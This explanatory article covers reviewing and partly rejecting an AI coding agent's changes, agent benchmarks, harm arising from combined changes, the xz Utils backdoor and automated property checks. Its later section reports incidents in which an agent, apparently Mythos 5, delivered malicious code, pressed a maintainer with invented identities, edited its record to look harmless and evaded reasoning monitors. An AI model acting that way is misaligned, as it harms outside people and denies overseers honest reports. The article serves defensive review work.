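Silent edits lowered the scores of all four models, and adding the message helped only GLM 5.1. Each figure comes from a single run in which one point is two tasks, so only MiniMax M2.7's losses are clearly more than chance. The messages were also wrong about the code, so these results are poor evidence about the effect of a truthful message that names a rejected change and explains the objection.

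Tan and colleagues then examined 526 failed runs on tasks that the models had solved without the edits. In 63.3% of these runs, the conflicting code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the model had replaced it with incorrect code, and in 11.6% it had made only part of the necessary correction. These proportions differed between models. Claude Opus 4.8 kept the conflicting code in only 17.2% of its failures, but replaced it with incorrect code in 37.9%.

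In one of those failures, Claude Opus 4.8 mistook the user's messages for a *prompt injection*, an outsider's attempt to slip instructions into the text an agent reads. It replied that it would ignore them and wrote the correct fix. But ignoring the messages left three copies of the inserted code in the file, and the model's own check then treated the faulty result as the intended one.

Results were similar on longer tasks, with average losses of 4.9 and 3.4 points on 25 tasks from each of two harder collections. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost nothing on the first collection but 8 and 10 points on the second, so their resistance to bad edits may not extend to longer tasks.

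After a rejection, as after these edits, the code no longer matches what the agent last saw or wrote. But the inserted edits were deliberately wrong, whereas a reviewer often has a good reason for rejecting something. In SWE-Touch, a model does well by overruling the user, and after a justified rejection the same behaviour would bring back unwanted code. The test therefore doesn't measure how often agents restore rejected work, but many of the models tested failed to notice when changed code no longer fit the task. An agent would have to notice the same thing about A and C once B is gone. Models released since these tests may do better.

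### Recovering from outdated knowledge

*SyncMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the underlying problem. An agent starts work at time T<sub>i</sub>. At a later time T<sub>k</sub>, the project is in state S<sub>k</sub> and the agent believes it is in state B<sub>k</sub>. The agent is *out of sync* if it doesn't know about an update made since T<sub>i</sub>, if B<sub>k</sub> differs from S<sub>k</sub>, or if work based on B<sub>k</sub> fails in S<sub>k</sub>. To recover, it has to find out which update it missed and correct its belief. In the export example, the missed update is the removal of B.

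The tests used 300 cases from 21 Python projects, each with one function replaced by an older version so that a test failed. The agent had 30 turns to find the cause and repair it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of seven models, succeeded in 28.18% of the cases by itself and in 33.70% when it could also query a second model that had access to the update and the solution. But the agents rarely queried the second model, and even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did so most often, used less than 5% of its turns for this.

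GPT-4o mini solved only about 4% of the cases alone, but 86.33% when it received full instructions at the start. Those instructions explained how to make the repair, so the figure overstates what an agent gains from being told only what changed. All seven models are also far behind current ones. Still, a reviewer who knows what changed should tell the agent without waiting for it to ask.

### Starting from partly finished code

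A fresh agent has no outdated record, but it may mistake unfinished work for finished work. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 tasks in which a weaker model had already tried and failed to fix the bug. The agents received the original bug report and the code containing the failed fix.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
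| Left the code unchanged | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Solved the task from the failed fix | 8.7% | 5.3% |
| Solved the same tasks from the original code | 27.3% | 24.4% |

Both models did much worse with the failed fix than without it. Gloaguen and colleagues also told the agents to reproduce the fault first and change nothing if it was already gone. This instruction worked well when the fault really was gone. With a failed fix in place, the agents left the code unchanged even more often, in 81.3% and 93.6% of cases.

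An accepted version is often partly finished in the same way. In the export example, it has an export handler, a database column and passing tests. A new agent given only the original request, to add a way to export reports, could reasonably conclude that somebody has already done it, so the user has to say what is missing.

### Repair, return or restart

After finding something unacceptable in the agent's work, a reviewer has three main choices.

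| Choice | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept part of the work and repair it by hand | The repair takes a few lines and the reviewer knows the code | The reviewer has to find the dependencies and test the result, and the agent's record is out of date |
| Return everything with the objection and ask for a new whole | Other changes rely on the one the reviewer dislikes | Another round of work, and another review that includes parts the reviewer had already approved |
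| Restart with a new agent from the accepted version | The conversation is full of failed attempts or conflicting instructions | The new agent has to read the project again and doesn't know the reasons for earlier decisions |

The choice matters only when something relies on the rejected change. If nothing does, as with F, the reviewer can reject it and carry on.

In the export example, a person can quickly repair the work by hand by undoing A and giving C its own check. Because the repair is so small, they may wrongly assume it doesn't need testing. If the agent continues, it also has to be told about the new check, or it may remove it as a duplicate of the shared one.

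Returning all six changes to the agent works best if the reviewer objects before pressing Undo, because the changes then stay in the files and still match the agent's record. The agent can narrow the shared check to the report handlers, or remove it and restore the old checks, and then test the complete result. If the reviewer accepts that result as a whole, people will use the version the agent tested. The agent may also alter things that were fine before, so the reviewer should compare the new version with both the previous version and the base version. VS Code's *Get an agent back on track* recommends this kind of follow-up when most of the work is useful. The follow-up should describe the problem, the expected result, the limits of the correction and how to verify it.

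VS Code also lets users edit the original request and resend it. This reverts the file changes from that request and every later one, so the agent starts over with the objection included in the request. This is a good option when the problem was in the request, for instance because it never said that the export must leave other parts of the application alone, but it also discards good work such as F.

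Restarting removes the old conversation, but according to VS Code, a new chat keeps the saved files, the user's standing instructions and any lasting memory. If the first agent had saved a note that a shared check protects all handlers, the next one could read it and repeat the mistake. Changes to databases and other side effects also remain. The guide advises users to give the new agent the accepted decisions, the current state and the criteria for checking the result.

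The accepted version should be sound before a new agent starts from it. In the export example, an agent that had never seen the base version might assume that the project's handlers normally have no permission checks and write the next one without them. The old agent has the three deleted checks in its record, so it can more easily repair this fault if someone tells it that B is gone.

### What to write to the agent

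If the reviewer has already pressed Undo on B and wants the same agent to finish the work, the message could be:

> I rejected B, the shared permission check, because it ran before every request in the application, which is too broad for this task. It is no longer in the files. Don't add it back in another form. I kept A, C, D, E and F, but A and C relied on B, so the three old report handlers and the new export handler now have no permission check. Read the current files before you edit anything. Restore the checks that A removed and add the same check to the export handler. Leave D and F as they are. Add tests to confirm that a user without permission can't open or export a report, then run the whole test suite. Tell me if anything else relied on B.

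The reason for the rejection matters because an agent that knows only that B is gone might write a similar check under a new name. The instruction to read the files comes before any editing because, in Liu and colleagues' tests, a notice did little for agents unless they reread the text. The third paragraph states what is missing, so the agent has no reason to treat the export as finished.

A reviewer who doesn't know which accepted changes relied on B can't write the second paragraph. The message should instead give the rejection and the reason, then ask the agent to list those changes before it edits anything.

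## When harm lies in the combination of harmless-looking changes

The faults described so far were accidents, in which a reviewer separated changes that belonged together. An agent, or a person steering it, could also cause harm on purpose by spreading it over several changes that each look acceptable. That person isn't always the user, because a stranger can steer an agent through a prompt injection.

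The concern rests on a short argument:

1. Reviewers judge changes one at a time.
2. Some properties, such as whether reports stay private, belong to the whole program and not to any single change.
3. A reviewer can therefore approve every change and still end up with an unsafe program.

The claim about reviewers is only partly true. Many read the whole pull request, and a test suite runs the whole program. But Keep and Undo buttons prompt reviewers to decide on each change separately, and more than a third of the developers in Rahman and colleagues' survey had trouble judging a change's overall effect. Reviewers also rarely see this week's changes next to last month's.

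Two more invented changes to the reporting application show how harm can come only from a combination. The first caches a copy of every exported report in the application's files folder. The second lets visitors open that folder without logging in, because the login page has to load the company's logo from it. Each change has a good reason and exposes nothing by itself, but together they let anyone open the exported reports.

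### Why secure parts can make an insecure whole

Daryl McCullough showed in the late 1980s that two systems can each have a security property and lose it once they exchange messages. The property was a form of *noninterference*, which means that nothing done by users with access to secrets affects what outsiders can see. The following is a simplified version of McCullough's example.

Two services handle secret messages. At noon, each publishes whether the number of messages it has sent and received that day is odd or even. Each service also sends a random number of dummy messages, so odd and even are equally likely whatever its users do. An outsider learns nothing about the users from either service's result.

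Now somebody connects the services so that they send their dummy messages to each other. Every dummy message raises both counts by one, because one service sends it and the other receives it. If the services exchange seven dummy messages and no user does anything, both publish "odd". If a user also sends one secret message to the first service, that service's count rises to eight and it publishes "even", while the other still publishes "odd". An outsider who sees two different results knows that somebody sent a secret message.

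The designers of either service could not have found a fault by examining it alone, and each result still reveals nothing without the other. John McLean explained in the 1990s why this kind of secrecy is hard to preserve. Many requirements, such as never showing an ordinary user a certain page, concern a single run of a program, but secrecy also depends on which other runs were possible. The outsider stays uncertain only as long as the published results fit both a day with secret messages and a day without them. Connecting the services makes some of these runs impossible, which removes the uncertainty that protected the users.

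McCullough also defined a stricter property, *restrictiveness*, that does survive such a connection. So secure parts sometimes make a secure whole, but someone has to show that the property in question carries over. These results are about connected systems and don't measure how often changes to real programs combine badly. Still, two changes to one program usually share more than two services do, including files, settings and a database, so there is little reason to expect them to combine more safely.

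### How a rejection affects the harm

Rejecting a change can prevent harm if the harm requires that change, or cause harm if the change is a safeguard. Let *P* be the set of changes that must all be present for the harm to occur, and *S* the set of safeguards, any one of which prevents it. An accepted version is harmful if it contains everything in *P* and nothing in *S*. For the exported copies, *P* contains the saved copies and the public folder, and *S* is empty. For the three old report handlers, *P* contains only A, which removes their permission checks, and *S* contains B, which adds the shared check.

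| Changes | Accept both | Accept only the first | Accept only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved copies, public folder | Anybody can open exported reports | Safe | Safe |
| A, B | Safe | Any user can read the old reports | Safe |

Rejecting a change in *P* prevents the harm, but a reviewer who rejects whatever looks unusual may cause it by removing a safeguard. A safeguard such as B can look like the most intrusive change in the set. Accepting everything doesn't always avoid harm either, because in the table's saved-copies example the full version is the harmful one.

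Rejecting one piece may prevent the harm only for a while. Suppose the reviewer keeps the saved copies in March and rejects the public folder. In June, a colleague who doesn't know about that decision asks an agent to repair the missing logo, and the agent opens the folder to visitors. The June diff shows only a small change to fix the logo, because the saved copies are already part of the base version.

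The closed-subset rule doesn't catch this, because neither change depends on the other. A list of forbidden combinations would catch it if somebody had recorded in March why the folder had to stay private. A better record is a test that requests a saved report as a visitor and checks that the request is refused. That test will fail in June even if nobody remembers why it was written.

### The xz Utils backdoor

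The logo and the saved copies could come from two programmers working independently, or from one person who planned the result. The diff and the exposure would be the same in both cases, so a reviewer can decide whether a version is safe to use without knowing what the author intended. A good reputation isn't a reason to skip the check either, as users of xz Utils, a set of data compression programs found on many Linux systems, learned in 2024.

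On 29 March, Freund (2024) disclosed in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that xz contained a *backdoor*, hidden code that could let an outsider into a system. One part existed only in the release files that people download, and most of the rest was in the project's repository, so anyone who examined only one of the two would have missed part of the backdoor. The project's maintainer, Collin (2024), stated in *XZ Utils backdoor* that a contributor called Jia Tan had created and signed both affected releases.

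Jia Tan was well known to the project by then. According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, he was announcing plans for the next release in September 2022 and merging changes directly into the repository by the end of that year. Because trust in a person had replaced some of the review, xz is weaker evidence about ordinary review. The hidden code was also malicious by itself, unlike the saved copies and the public folder. But the case shows that a person can spread a harmful result over several places and deliver it together with useful work.

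Freund found the backdoor because the finished software behaved oddly. Remote logins on some machines were using too much processor time, and a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Few Linux distributions had adopted the affected releases by then, most of them only in pre-release versions.

In *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024), CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommended that users replace the whole release with an earlier, uncompromised version, such as 5.4.6, and look for signs of malicious activity. Reverting discarded the good changes along with the bad, but users could do it the same day.

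Sorting the good changes from the bad took longer. Tukaani, the project behind xz, published the first draft of its review notes on 15 April and version 1.0, together with clean releases, on 29 May, two months after the disclosure. In the notes, Tukaani accepted some of Jia Tan's changes as sound and described others as pointless but technically correct. Outsiders had suspected one change because of the time zone recorded with it, but there was an innocent explanation. Jia Tan had put the change in Collin's name by agreement, because Collin had written much of it. So a hostile author's work can include sound changes, and a change can look suspicious for reasons unrelated to its effect.

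Delalande (2024), replying to Freund on the same mailing list, hoped that recent Linux kernel changes involving the same person would get extra scrutiny. A company that finds a harmful change from an agent should likewise recheck what else the agent did in that session and in other sessions with the same instructions.

A project can review its accumulated changes from time to time, even when there is no sign of trouble. The reviewer compares the current version with the last one somebody examined as a whole. In the logo example, a comparison between February and June would show the saved copies and the public folder in the same diff. Such a comparison also leaves out code that somebody added and later removed, so the reviewer has less to read than in a change-by-change history.

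### What AI agents have done

AI agents have submitted harmful code to a real project without being asked to. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested seven models on exercises in breaking into simulated computer networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and acted against real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

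In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. The conditions were unusual in that the agents had open internet access, the developers' filters against cyberattacks were off, and in some runs a faulty task description led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules.

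The same report describes an agent that left public instructions online for reusing accounts and other material it had created. Agents in some later runs found and used these, even though UK AISI had started each run separately. An investigator who read only one of those later runs would not have seen where its material came from, just as the June diff doesn't show the saved copies.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in its own tests in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python programmers install software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned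 exercise. A search of about 481 million records of model activity found no other case as severe.

An agent can mislead a reviewer even if it isn't hiding anything. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 had reasoned, against strong evidence, that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to conclude that nobody was being harmed. A convincing summary of a set of changes could mislead a human reviewer in the same way.

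Asking the agent about a change's dangers is also an unreliable safeguard. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the July incident in a simulation and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 pieces of this evidence, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, but when they asked it directly in the same situation, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Likewise, an agent may correctly answer a reviewer's question about the dangers of a change that it would make anyway.

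The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises to see how often the models would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
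| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The low figures for the newer Anthropic models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because these models were also more likely to recognise the exercise as a test of their conduct. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its commands were fabricated.

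All these incidents involved code that was harmful by itself, and one careful maintainer was enough to stop the one in the open-source project. Neither UK AISI nor Anthropic reported an agent deliberately splitting a harmful result across several changes that each looked acceptable. In an earlier study closer to a reviewer's situation, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding assistants would sabotage AI safety research and confirmed no instance of it. For now, the case for expecting such behaviour from agents rests on the argument that harmless-looking changes can combine to cause harm, and on what a person did to xz. Accidental combinations are the more common reason to check the whole program.

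### Checking a few properties on every accepted version

Reviewers don't have time to treat every combination of changes as suspect. A project that accepts 1,000 changes in a year has 499,500 pairs of changes and more than 166 million groups of three. Even a small team with several agents could accept that many changes in a year.

People use far fewer versions, though, and only those need checking. The team can write down a few security properties that must always hold and check them on each accepted version. Five properties and 1,000 versions make 5,000 checks, and a computer can run most of them. For example, the check for the saved copies requests a saved report as a visitor. It works no matter which changes caused the exposure, in what order, or why.

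For the reporting application, the list might begin like this:

| Property | How to check it | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Only users with permission can read or export a report | Send the requests as an ordinary user and expect refusals | A or C without B |
| Visitors can't open any file with report data | Export a report that contains a made-up word, log out, and search everything a visitor can open for that word | The saved copies with the public folder |
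| The release contains only what is in the repository | Build the release again from the repository and compare the two | Code that exists only in the release files, like one part of the xz backdoor |
| The application contacts only the outside services on a list | Run it in a container that blocks and records all other connections | A new package and a new setting that together send data elsewhere |

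Some of these checks need a person to interpret the result. Release files often include generated material that isn't in the repository, such as finished manuals, so someone has to explain each difference. In the xz case, comparing the release files with the repository would have revealed only part of the backdoor, because the rest was in both.

Testing stated properties also catches a fault that comparing the base, full and accepted versions can miss. If visitors can already open the reports in the base version, all three versions behave the same way, so the comparison doesn't detect the fault. A test of the stated property fails on all three because it checks each version against a requirement.

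People should write the list before the agent starts, and keep the checks outside the changes under review. Otherwise a reviewer might reject a check together with the feature it came with, or accept an agent's edit that weakens it. If an agent needs to change a check, somebody should decide separately whether to allow it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) applies a similar principle to testing AI models, where the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

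A list like this covers only the harms that somebody thought of. Checking the kind of secrecy McCullough studied also takes more than one run. Testing each of the two message services alone would find nothing, so a tester would have to run the connected system many times, with and without a secret message, and compare both published results together.

Freund found the xz backdoor after noticing how long failed logins took, which few projects would have listed as something to check. Somebody should therefore investigate an unexplained change in speed, network traffic or error messages even when every check has passed. The periodic review of accumulated changes can be limited to the code that handles permissions, stored reports and releases, where a harm nobody had listed would do the most damage.
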